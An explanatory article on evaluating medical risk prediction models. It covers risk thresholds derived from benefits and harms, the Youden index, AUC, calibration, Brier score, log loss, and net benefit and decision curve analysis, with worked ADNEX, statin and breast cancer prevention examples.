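# Risk Thresholds and Net Benefit in Evaluating Prediction Models, and How Threshold-Free Measures Mislead

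## Predicted risks and the measures used to judge them

A risk prediction model estimates the probability that a person or case has a condition or will develop it. Doctors use such models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, or that a patient will have a heart attack within five years. Statisticians call the predicted outcome the event. The model may be a regression equation with a few inputs, such as age and blood pressure, or a neural network that takes in a whole electrocardiogram, but either way it outputs a probability for each person.

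Judging such a model is hard, partly because there are so many ways to do it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 performance measures for models of yes-or-no events. Most of these measure how well predictions match outcomes. Only three measure the quality of the decisions people would make with the predictions, and a model can match outcomes fairly well and still lead to poor decisions.

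### From a risk to a decision

A predicted risk is useful in practice when someone would act differently because of it. Columbia Public Health's online guide *Risk Prediction* pairs questions about risk with decisions. For example, a patient's chance of a heart attack bears on whether to take aspirin, and the number of heart attacks expected in a housing project bears on how many defibrillators to put there. Most of the literature on evaluating models deals with decisions about individual people, like the one about aspirin.

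For those decisions somebody has to choose a threshold probability, or risk threshold, which is the lowest predicted risk at which they would intervene. For example, the ADNEX model estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and Van Calster and colleagues give 10% as the threshold that experts often recommend. Women with a predicted risk of 10% or more would have advanced surgery, and the others a more conservative operation. The 10% threshold is based on the benefits and harms of the operations, not on how well ADNEX predicts. The same approach works for a test with only a positive or negative result, which Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, treat as a model that gives a risk of 1 to everyone who tests positive and 0 to everyone else.

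Suppose a model predicts risks for 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the event. At a threshold of 10%, it flags 300 people, and 80 of them have the event.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 220 (false positives) | 300 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 680 (true negatives) | 700 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the population with the event (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Sensitivity is the share of events that the model flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of people without the event whom the model does not flag (680 of 900, or about 76%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the event (80 of 300, or about 27%). The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have the event (680 of 700, or about 97%).

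Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse because the same 80 people are the numerator of both. Sensitivity is calculated among the people who turn out to have the event, and nobody knows who they are on the day of the prediction. Positive predictive value is calculated among the people the model flags, and the doctor and patient can see the flag that day. However, predictive values change with prevalence, as Columbia Public Health warns. If the sensitivity and specificity stay as they are in the table but only 10 people in 1,000 have the event, the model flags 8 of those 10 and about 242 of the other 990, and the positive predictive value drops from 27% to about 3%.

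### Peirce's two questions

An evaluator with such a table can ask whether the model predicts well, or better than some rival, and whether acting on it would do more good than harm. The American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce separated these two questions in 1884, in a two-page paper in *Science* prompted by a run of tornado forecasts.

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" that J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, made for districts of the central and eastern United States in the spring of 1884. He forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He missed 23 tornadoes and correctly forecast none on the other 2,680 occasions, so 96.6% of all his forecasts were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time.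 Similarly, the model in the table above classifies 760 of 1,000 people correctly, while a rule that flags nobody classifies 900 correctly.

Peirce imagined that an infallible witness had answered some fraction of the questions and that an ignorant one, guessing at random, had answered the rest. The fraction that reproduces the actual table is his measure of what he called the science of the method. The algebra comes down to a subtraction:

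science of the method = (true positives ÷ all events) − (false positives ÷ all nonevents)

Finley's forecasts score 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523. The table of 1,000 people scores 80/100 − 220/900, or 0.556. The same table would result if an infallible witness answered 55.6% of the cases, catching about 56 events, and a guesser flagged 55% of the remaining people, catching about 24 more events and raising 220 false alarms. A rule that flags nobody scores zero.

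The formula equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. W. J. Youden arrived at it again in 1950 for medical tests, as Beh (2024) points out in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, and medical researchers call it the Youden index. Ebert and Milne (2022) argue in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* that it is the only skill score in the literature that is adequate for forecasts of events such as avalanches and tornadoes. Their claim is about skill, however, and the index has a weakness as a guide to decisions because it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which Van Calster and colleagues say is almost never true in medicine.

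Peirce had a second formula, for the average profit per prediction, which he called the utility of the method. Let P be the profit from intervening on a person who has the event and L the loss from intervening on a person who does not. Then

utility of the method = (true positives × P − false positives × L) ÷ number of people

For the table this is (80P − 220L)/1,000. If P is nine times L, people who act on the flags gain an average of 0.5L per person. If P is only twice L, they lose an average of 0.06L per person and would do better to ignore the model. The science of the method is 0.556 in both cases. Net benefit, now the most common measure of whether a medical model is worth using, comes from this second formula.

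Rousson and Zumbrunn found the same gap in real data. They modelled death from coronary heart disease within 30 years among 4,658 participants in the Framingham Heart Study. The cut-off with the highest Youden index was 30.6%. They then used that cut-off to flag participants and calculated the flags' utility for decision-makers with different thresholds. The flags were useful when the decision-maker's threshold was near 30.6%, but as it moved away from that figure, their utility quickly fell below that of treating everyone or treating no one.

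### Discrimination and calibration

A table of flagged and unflagged people depends on one threshold. Several common measures need no threshold because they use the predicted risks themselves. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model in the table predicts only two risks, 26.7% for each of the 300 flagged people and 2.9% for each of the other 700.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people with the event above people without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained the area to radiologists as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased person ranks above a randomly chosen nondiseased one. Random guessing gives an AUC of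 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one event and one nonevent. The event has the higher risk in 54,400 pairs and the lower risk in 4,400. The other 31,200 pairs are tied, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is (54,400 + 15,600)/90,000, or about 0.78.

The AUC depends only on the order of the risks, so it can be calculated from ratings that aren't probabilities. In one of Hanley and McNeil's examples, a reader rated 109 CT images on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal", and the AUC was 0.89.

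Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the event. The two-risk model is calibrated because the event occurs as often as predicted in both groups, in 80 of 300 high-risk people (26.7%) and 20 of 700 low-risk people (2.9%). A cruder check compares the number of events with the sum of everyone's predicted risks. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women whose data were not used to develop it, but the number with a malignant tumour was 23% higher than predicted.

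ADNEX was somewhat miscalibrated, but a model can rank people just as well with far worse calibration. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this by dividing every ADNEX risk by 100. The order of the patients doesn't change, so neither does the AUC, yet even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would now fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Dividing the risks in the two-risk model by 100 also leaves its AUC at 0.78, but the highest risk becomes 0.27%, so nobody reaches the 10% threshold and the model flags none of the 100 events.

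### Proper measures, the Brier score and log loss

A measure is proper if, in expectation, no wrong set of probabilities scores better than the correct ones. It is strictly proper if, in expectation, every wrong set scores worse. The AUC is proper but not strictly proper, because dividing every risk by 100 leaves it unchanged. Percentage correct at a 10% threshold is not proper. The calibrated two-risk model classifies 76% of people correctly at that threshold, but dividing its risks by 100 raises this to 90%, because the model then flags nobody and most people do not have the event. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX to the new patients, every strictly proper measure improved, while all but one of the improper summaries of classification got markedly worse.

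The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 and a nonevent as 0. Lower is better. It is strictly proper, and the reason takes one line of algebra. If a person's true risk is q and the model gives p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The choice of p affects only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. The two-risk model has a Brier score of 0.078. Predicting the prevalence, 10%, for everybody gives a score of 0.090. Dividing the model's risks by 100 gives 0.100, so this miscalibration worsens the Brier score even though it did not change the AUC.

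Log loss, or cross-entropy, is also strictly proper, and lower is better. Each person's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and the log loss is the average of these penalties. A squared error cannot exceed 1, but this penalty has no upper limit, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. For somebody who has the event, the penalty is 4.6 if the predicted risk was 1% and 9.2 if it was 0.01%. The log loss is 0.265 for the two-risk model, 0.325 when everybody is given the prevalence as their risk, and 0.638 for the divided risks.

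### Good predictions and good decisions

Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination and calibration do not show that a model can aid decisions about ovarian surgery, and that there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful. Although the Brier score is proper, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) found in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that the score's ranking of tests can shift inappropriately with prevalence.

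The two-risk model is perfectly calibrated and has a respectable AUC, but it can change what a doctor does only if the doctor's threshold for intervening lies between its two predicted risks, 2.9% and 26.7%. A doctor who would intervene at any risk above 2% treats all 1,000 people, and could do so without the model. A doctor who would intervene only at 30% or more treats nobody. The AUC, the Brier score and log loss are the same whatever the doctor's threshold.

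Sensitivity and specificity do depend on a threshold, but they leave out the relative harms of the two kinds of mistake. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a new test whose specificity is ten points higher than the standard test's and whose sensitivity is five points lower. Among 1,000 people with 100 events, the new test would spare 90 people a needless intervention and miss 5 more events. Its Youden index is 0.05 higher, so it is the better test by Peirce's "science of the method." Patients gain from the switch only if 18 needless interventions are worse than one missed event. Many people would say that an untreated breast cancer is worse than 18 unnecessary biopsies, but for a milder disease or a riskier procedure they might well say the opposite, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

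## Setting the risk threshold from benefits and harms

The threshold probability depends only on the benefit of a necessary intervention and the harm of an unnecessary one, neither of which comes from the prediction model. Deciding how many unnecessary interventions would be as bad as one missed event is therefore enough to set the threshold.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a person has probability p of the event. Let B be the benefit of intervening on somebody who has the event, meaning how much better off that person is with the intervention than without it. Let H be the harm of intervening on somebody who does not have the event. B and H are the profit and the loss in Peirce's utility formula. They can be in any unit (deaths, years of healthy life, money) as long as both use the same one.

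Intervening brings the benefit B with probability p and the harm H with probability 1 − p. On average it does more good than harm when

pB > (1 − p)H

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)B gives

p/(1 − p) > H/B

The left side is the odds of the event, so the odds at the threshold equal the harm divided by the benefit. Solving for p gives the threshold itself:

threshold = H/(B + H)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. If the benefit equals the harm, the threshold is 50%. The formula holds only if p is the person's actual risk, so the predictions must be calibrated.

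Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this idea into medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* Thresholds can lie almost anywhere between 0% and 100%. As *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

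In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer later added the option of testing first, which gives two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test and act on the result between them. Suppose the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, so that the treatment threshold without a test is 10%, and there is a harmless test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 76%. The two thresholds are then about 3% and 30%. The test could not change the decision for a patient below 3%, because even a positive result would leave the risk under 10%, or for a patient above 30%, because even a negative result would leave it over 10%.

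### The weather forecaster's version

Meteorologists had the same rule much earlier. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. Consider a road authority that has to decide whether to grit a road tonight. Gritting costs C whether or not ice forms. Not gritting costs nothing if the road stays clear and L if it freezes, so it costs pL on average. The authority should grit when C is less than pL, which means when

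p > C/L

The ratio C/L, called the cost-loss ratio, is equivalent to the medical threshold H/(B + H). If ice forms, gritting saves L − C, which is the benefit B. If ice does not form, gritting wastes C, which is the harm H. The threshold is therefore C/(L − C + C) = C/L.

Richardson lists cost-loss ratios that researchers have worked out for real users: 0.03 for raisin growers drying their fruit, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A road authority should therefore send out the gritters once the chance of ice reaches one in eight. Papers on AI weather models use the same rule to estimate what their forecasts are worth to different users, for example *GenCast* (2023) and *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026).

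### Why the threshold belongs to the intervention

Suppose a heart attack does 100 units of harm, and a pill does 2 units of harm to everyone who takes it, through side effects and inconvenience. The pill cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25%. For somebody with risk p, it prevents an average of 0.25 × p × 100 = 25p units of harm. That is more than the pill's 2 units when p is above 8%, so the threshold is 8%.

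Now suppose a better pill has the same side effects but cuts the risk by 40%. It prevents an average loss of 40p, so the threshold falls to 5%. Somebody with a 6% risk should take the second pill but not the first, even though the same model predicted the 6% in both cases.

The general formula gives the same answers. With the first pill, a person who would otherwise have a heart attack gains 25 − 2 = 23 units on average, and a person who would not have one loses 2. The threshold is therefore 2/(23 + 2) = 8%.

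*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a shortcut for preventive treatments like this one. The threshold is the harm of the treatment, measured as a fraction of the harm of the event, divided by the relative risk reduction (here 0.02/0.25 = 8%). They derived it because Pauker and Kassirer's formula was meant for a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease now. In prevention, a heart attack is both the event whose risk the doctor estimates and the outcome that the drug changes, so a careless calculation can count it twice. The threshold can also reflect a patient's own values, so a patient who minds the pill's harms twice as much as the calculation assumed has a threshold of 16%.

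### Some thresholds in use

The table shows thresholds from three areas of medicine. The last column gives the reciprocal of the odds at the threshold, which is the largest number of false positives a decision-maker with that threshold would accept for each true positive.

| Decision | Threshold | False positives accepted per true positive |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced surgery for an ovarian tumour | 5% | 19 |
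| | 10% | 9 |
| | 40% | 1.5 |
| Statins, 10-year risk of heart attack or stroke | 3% | 32 |
| | 5% | 19 |
| | 7.5% | 12 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer, 5-year risk | 1.66% | 59 |
| | 2% | 49 |
| | 3% | 32 |

Van Calster and colleagues discussed thresholds for ovarian tumours with clinicians from different countries and arrived at a range of 5% to 40%, which includes the usual 10%. A cancer risk below 5% would always be too low to recommend advanced surgery, and a risk above 40% would always be too high to recommend conservative surgery.

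American guidelines used a 7.5% risk threshold for statins from 2013 until 2026. Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, notes that this corresponds to a tradeoff of 12 to 1. That is the ratio of B to H, which is easy to misread as how many times worse a heart attack is than taking a statin. In the pill example with the 8% threshold, a heart attack is 50 times as bad as taking the pill, but the ratio of B to H is only 11.5 because the pill prevents a quarter of heart attacks.

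The 2026 guideline lowered the treatment threshold and changed the risk model at the same time. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, doctors should estimate risk with a new set of equations, called PREVENT, and start treatment at a 10-year risk of 5% or more. From 3% to 5%, treatment is reasonable after a discussion with the patient. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) lists three reasons for the new thresholds. The new equations give risks 40–50% lower than the old ones did, about as many adults reach 3% on the new equations as reached 5% on the old, and in trials the benefits of statins exceeded the harms at 10-year event rates of 3% or more.

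Only the last of these weighs benefits against harms. The other two make sense if the old equations overestimated risk. In that case, doctors who treated patients at a predicted risk of 7.5% were treating them at an actual risk of about 4%, and accepting well over 20 false positives per true positive instead of 12. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, used national survey data to estimate the effects of the new equations and the lower threshold separately. Using the new equations with the old 7.5% threshold would have cut the number of adults taking statins or advised to take them by 10.4 million. Lowering the threshold to 5% brought back 7.4 million of them, so the new equations with the 5% threshold are still slightly stricter than the old rule.

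The guideline also allows statins for people aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is 10% or more. This threshold needs its own comparison of benefits and harms, because a heart attack within 30 years is a different event from one within ten and these patients may take the drug for much longer. Diao and colleagues estimated that, counting all the optional criteria, the guideline allows statins for 20.8 million more adults than the previous one, mainly because of the 30-year criterion.

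The risk thresholds for breast cancer prevention are still in dispute. Tamoxifen lowers the risk of breast cancer but has serious side effects. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) report in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that the historical standard is 1.66%, researchers often cite 2%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends 3%. According to *Risk determination and prevention of breast cancer*, the Task Force's 2013 guideline used 1.66% as the cutoff for increased risk, but suggested that 3% might be better for advising treatment once toxicity is taken into account. The guideline also advised that the balance of benefits and harms depends on a woman's age, her race or ethnicity, the drug, and whether she has a uterus, since tamoxifen can cause uterine cancer.

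In a large trial described in *Pharmacological Prevention in Breast Cancer*, tamoxifen reduced invasive breast cancers over five years from 43 to 22 per 1,000 women, or by about 49%. If this relative reduction is the same at every level of risk, about 123 women with a 1.66% risk have to take the drug to prevent one cancer, compared with about 68 women with a 3% risk. The dispute is about which of these numbers is acceptable, and people who know both can still disagree.

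### Eliciting a range

It is hard to put a number on B or H directly, but easier to say how many unnecessary treatments would be acceptable in order to treat one person who needs it. If the answer is n, the threshold is 1/(1 + n). Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, recommend asking for the lowest and highest sensible answers, which gives a range of thresholds. In their ovarian cancer example, someone who accepts 16 unnecessary operations per cancer found has a threshold of 6%, and a very cautious person might go as low as 1%. The upper end rarely exceeds 50% for severe illnesses, because most people consider a missed case worse than a false positive.

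The question needs careful wording because the wording affects the threshold. "How many operations would you do to find one cancer?" includes the operation that finds it, while "How many unnecessary operations would you accept?" does not. An answer of ten means a threshold of 10% with the first wording and 9% with the second, which hardly matters, but an answer of two means 50% with the first and 33% with the second.

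A stated threshold can be checked against current practice. A doctor who has no model and operates on every woman with a suspicious tumour is acting as if the threshold is below the prevalence of cancer among those women. If 49% of them have cancer and the doctor states a threshold of 60%, either the stated threshold or the practice is wrong, unless something else, such as a shortage of surgeons, explains the difference.

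Wynants and colleagues point out that physicians tend to weigh benefits and harms differently from patients, and that patients' views matter more in the end.

### Three myths about thresholds

Wynants and colleagues describe three common beliefs that lead people to choose thresholds badly or use them in the wrong place.

Risk estimates are usually more useful than risk groups. Dividing people into "high-risk" and "low-risk" groups throws away information, because people with nearly the same risk can fall into different groups and people with very different risks can fall into the same one. A woman with a 30% risk of cancer might be classified as "low-risk", but if she knew the number she might well want more tests. Couples with fertility problems can also use an estimate of their chance of pregnancy, even from a model that discriminates only moderately well. Wynants and colleagues make an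 exception for settings such as emergency medicine, where there is no time to deliberate and a risk group with a recommendation attached is more practical.

Weather forecasts show how much value can be lost by replacing probabilities with yes-or-no labels. Richardson studied yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. When the forecasters gave probabilities and each user acted at their own threshold, every user gained more and many more users benefited.

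The best threshold depends on the benefits and harms of treatment, so a statistician cannot calculate it from the data alone. Wynants and colleagues work out a threshold for ADNEX from the estimated percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness in each situation. This is 95% for women whose cancer the doctors miss, 15% for women whose cancer they find and treat, 5% for women who have an unneeded operation, and 0% for women without cancer who have no operation. The benefit of treating a cancer is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, the harm of an unneeded operation is 5, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

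The cutoff that classified the most women correctly in the study data was 31%. The model's sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 61% at the 6% threshold, compared with 88% and 85% at 31%. Cancer was present in 41% of the women, so moving from 6% to 31% would spare about 142 of every 1,000 women a needless operation but miss about 41 more cancers. Using the harm estimates above, the avoided operations would prevent about 7 cases of death or severe illness, and the missed cancers would add about 33.

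The 31% cutoff does so badly because maximising accuracy treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. This sets B = H in the formula, which gives a threshold of 50%. The most accurate cutoff in the data was 31% instead of 50%, so the predicted risks must have been somewhat miscalibrated, or chance played a part. Flores and colleagues show that accuracy is equivalent to net benefit at a threshold of 50%, and they note that using it in a criminal court would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. Even so, they found that more than half of the 2024 papers on yes-or-no classifiers at two major machine learning conferences reported accuracy.

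The Youden index contains a different assumption that is harder to spot. If a population has 410 events and 590 nonevents, finding one more event adds 1/410 to the index and one more false positive subtracts 1/590. Finding an event is therefore worth 590/410, or about 1.4, false positives, which implies a threshold of 41%, the same as the prevalence. At any prevalence, maximising the Youden index means adopting that prevalence as the threshold.

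That figure doesn't depend on anyone's view of cancer or surgery. If the prevalence were 1 in 2,000, the index would imply that missing one case is as bad as about 2,000 false positives, though the disease and its treatment would be the same. Cook gives a more ordinary example from the Women's Health Study, in which the average 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease was about 3%. Using that average as the cutoff would classify about 28% of the women as high-risk, at a time when the threshold for statins was 7.5%.

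Cutoffs taken from the data are also unstable. Another sample from the same population can give a different "optimal" cutoff, especially if the samples are small, and accuracy at the chosen cutoff tends to be lower in new patients. A threshold based on benefits and harms does not have this problem, although the estimates of benefit and harm can be wrong.

The threshold depends on the decision being made, and the remaining myth is that it is part of the model. A hospital might use the same ovarian model to decide on surgery and on an MRI scan, and surgery calls for a higher threshold because it does more harm. Wynants and colleagues stress that a model has no single sensitivity, since ADNEX's is 97% at a threshold of 10% and 76% at a threshold of 50%. They therefore recommend that researchers test a model at a range of thresholds and leave the choice of a single one to a later economic analysis.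 Tying a threshold to one model can cause problems, as it did with statins. For more than a decade 7.5% was a cutoff on one particular calculator, and when the calculator changed, 7.5% no longer meant what doctors had thought it did.

### Are thresholds too subjective?

Benefits and harms depend partly on values, so critics can fairly call the threshold a matter of opinion. Thresholds for ovarian surgery range from 5% to 40%. Wynants and colleagues concede that reliable data on costs and benefits are rarely available, and that estimates from one time or place may not hold in another. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that doctors have not widely used the threshold model because its thresholds often look implausibly different from those at which doctors treat.

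Some of that gap comes from misusing the formulas. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that people have applied the formula for uncertain diagnoses to preventive treatments, where it gives too high a threshold, and that calculations often ignore patients' values. People also don't always maximise expected benefit, and may give extra weight to decisions they would regret. That is a good reason to ask doctors and patients for their thresholds as well as calculating them from trial data, but a weaker reason to abandon thresholds, since doctors' habits could be wrong too.

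The bigger problem with the objection is that nobody can avoid the choice. Picking the cutoff with the highest accuracy assumes that both errors are equally bad, while maximising the Youden index makes their relative weight depend on the prevalence. Intervening on everyone, or on no one, also implies a view about where the threshold lies. These are all value judgments, and they are harder to challenge because they are unstated.

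An evaluator doesn't need everyone to agree on a threshold. If a model leads to better decisions than the alternatives at every threshold from 5% to 40%, a surgeon at one end of the range and a patient at the other can both use it. If it helps only above 30%, the evaluator can report that, and people with lower thresholds will know not to use it. At their thresholds, none of those clinicians would choose a conservative operation for a woman with a 45% risk of cancer, so a model that improves decisions only at thresholds above 40% is no use for this surgery.

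## Calculating net benefit and reading a decision curve

At a chosen threshold, an evaluator can count the people a model flags correctly and those it flags by mistake. Net benefit combines the two counts into one number. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), where they compared models that predict whether a prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles, a pair of glands next to the prostate. They wanted a measure that accounted for the consequences of decisions but needed only the data set used to test the models.

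### The formula

If TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and N the number of people, then

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × threshold/(1 − threshold)

TP/N is the share of people who would get the intervention and have the event, and FP/N is the share who would get it but not have the event. The last factor, H/B, is the odds at the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

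The odds work like the exchange rate a wine importer needs to calculate profit when buying in euros and selling in dollars, a comparison Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) make in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*. Net benefit is Peirce's "utility of the method" divided by P, the profit from a correct intervention. Dividing by P leaves only the ratio of L, the loss from an unnecessary intervention, to P, so neither value has to be estimated separately.

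Net benefit is measured in true positives per person. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 events in every 100 people with no unnecessary interventions, as Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. In prevention, true positives can include people whom the treatment does not save. For statins, *The continuous net benefit* (2026) defines a true positive as somebody who takes the drug and would have had a cardiovascular event without it. Many of these people will have the event despite taking the drug, and the benefit B accounts for this because it is an average over all of them.

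The same threshold must determine both whom the model flags and how heavily each false positive counts. Flagging people at 10% while weighting false positives as if the threshold were 20% would mean treating people with predicted risks between 10% and 20%, even though the weights imply that treating them does more harm than good.

### ADNEX at a threshold of 10%

Van Calster and colleagues give the full counts for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, in 894 new patients. The counts at the usual 10% threshold are as follows.

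| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for advanced surgery | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

The net benefit of using ADNEX is

414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9 = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443

Without a model, the surgeons could do advanced surgery on everybody. That would find all 434 cancers at the price of 460 unneeded advanced operations:

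434/894 − 460/894 × 1/9 = 0.485 − 0.057 = 0.428

Conservative surgery for everybody gives no true positives and no false positives, so its net benefit is zero. ADNEX therefore has the highest net benefit of the three strategies, 0.0144 more than advanced surgery for all.

In the table, using ADNEX instead of advanced surgery for all spares 296 women an unneeded advanced operation but misses 20 cancers. At nine unneeded operations to one cancer found, sparing 296 women is worth as much as finding 32.9 cancers. Subtracting the 20 missed cancers leaves 12.9, and dividing that by the 894 women gives a gain in net benefit of 0.0144.

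### One gain in two units

A gain of 0.0144 is equivalent to finding 1.4 more cancers per 100 women with no more unneeded operations. Multiplying by nine expresses the same gain as about 13 fewer unneeded advanced operations per 100 women with no cancer missed. Because both figures express one gain, claiming 1.4 more cancers found as well as 13 fewer operations would count it twice. Neither figure describes what happened to the 894 women, since ADNEX did miss cancers.

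The mistake is easy to make because papers sometimes print both figures side by side. *Precision cardiovascular risk prediction in type 1 diabetes* reports that, at a threshold of 10%, an addition to a cardiovascular risk model gave 4 more correct interventions and 37 fewer unnecessary ones per 10,000 people. Since 37 is about nine times 4, these are almost certainly the same gain expressed in two ways, but a reader who did not know the formula would take them for two separate gains.

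Vickers and colleagues recommend counting interventions avoided when the usual practice is to intervene on everybody, because the purpose of a model is then to spare people. The formula for that version is

TN/N − FN/N × (1 − threshold)/threshold

where TN and FN are the numbers of true and false negatives. For ADNEX it gives 296/894 − 20/894 × 9, or 0.130, which is the 13 operations per 100 women. The exchange rate is much steeper at low thresholds. *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* applies this version to blood tests for many cancers at once, in patients whom English guidelines would refer for investigation because their risk of cancer is at least 3%. At 3%, one cancer that a negative test causes doctors to overlook cancels out 32 avoided referrals.

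### Where the missed cancers went

The original formula has no term for true negatives or for false negatives, the worst outcome in the table, but Van Calster and colleagues explain that the weights already account for both. The benefit B is the difference between finding a cancer and missing it, and the harm H is the difference between an unneeded advanced operation and correctly avoiding one.

A calculation with all four outcomes confirms this. Suppose that advanced surgery does 10 units of harm to any woman who has it, that a missed cancer does 100, and that a woman with a benign tumour who has conservative surgery suffers none. Then B is 100 − 10 = 90 and H is 10, which gives a threshold of 10%. The total harm with ADNEX is

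20 × 100 + 414 × 10 + 164 × 10 + 296 × 0 = 7,780 units

Conservative surgery for everybody would miss 434 cancers and do 43,400 units of harm, 35,620 more than ADNEX. Dividing this difference by 90 converts it into true positives, and dividing by the 894 women gives 0.443 true positives per woman, the same net benefit as before. Advanced surgery for everybody would do 8,940 units of harm, 1,160 more than ADNEX, and the same two divisions give a difference in net benefit of 0.0144. Any other set of harms with B nine times H would give the same results.

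### What it takes to beat the default strategies

Intervening on everybody and intervening on nobody are the default strategies, and a model improves decisions only if its net benefit is higher than that of both. Rearranging the formula gives a quick check for each:

- The model beats intervening on nobody if the flagged people have an event rate above the threshold.
- The model beats intervening on everybody if the unflagged people have an event rate below the threshold.

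Among the women ADNEX flagged, 414 of 578 (72%) had cancer, far more than 10%. Among those it did not flag, 20 of 316 (6.3%) had cancer. That is only a little under 10%, so the gain over giving every woman advanced surgery is small.

If the threshold is below the prevalence, intervening on everybody has a positive net benefit, and a useful model must have a higher one. If the threshold is above the prevalence, intervening on everybody does more harm than good, so the model should be compared with intervening on nobody, which has a net benefit of zero. The whole 5% to 40% range for ovarian surgery lies below the 49% prevalence in these data, so ADNEX should be compared with advanced surgery for all throughout that range.

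For the same reason, net benefits from different populations are not comparable. Suppose ADNEX kept its sensitivity and specificity in a hospital where only 20% of the tumours were malignant. Its net benefit would drop from 0.443 to 0.159, but that of advanced surgery for all would drop further, from 0.428 to 0.111. The gain from using the model would therefore rise from 0.015 to 0.048, even though the model's net benefit would be much lower.

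### Standardised net benefit

A perfect model finds every event and raises no false alarms, so its net benefit equals the prevalence. Standardised net benefit is net benefit divided by the prevalence, so its maximum is 1. For ADNEX it is 0.443/0.485, or 0.91, and for giving everybody advanced surgery it is 0.88. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, prefer this version because it helps readers judge whether a value is large or small. In their example, the prevalence is 10% and a model has a net benefit of 0.055 at a threshold of 6%. The standardised value is 55%, so the model does as much good as intervening on 55% of the people with the event and on nobody else.

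Decision scientists object that prevalence is an important part of a model's usefulness and that dividing by it hides what the number means. Standardising also does not make results from different populations equivalent. In the imaginary hospital with a 20% prevalence, ADNEX's standardised net benefit would be 0.80 instead of 0.91, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same. Dividing by the prevalence rescales every strategy's net benefit equally, so it never changes which strategy is best.

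### The test tradeoff

In decision theory, the strategy with the highest expected benefit is the right choice, however small its lead. This rule applies when the strategies take equal resources to carry out, but a model may need a scan, a blood test or somebody's time. The test tradeoff helps decide whether a gain in net benefit justifies those resources. *Evaluating a New Marker for Risk Prediction Using the Test Tradeoff* (Baker, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2012) defines it as the minimum number of tests that must be traded for a true positive for the new marker to increase net benefit. It is the reciprocal of the gain in net benefit.

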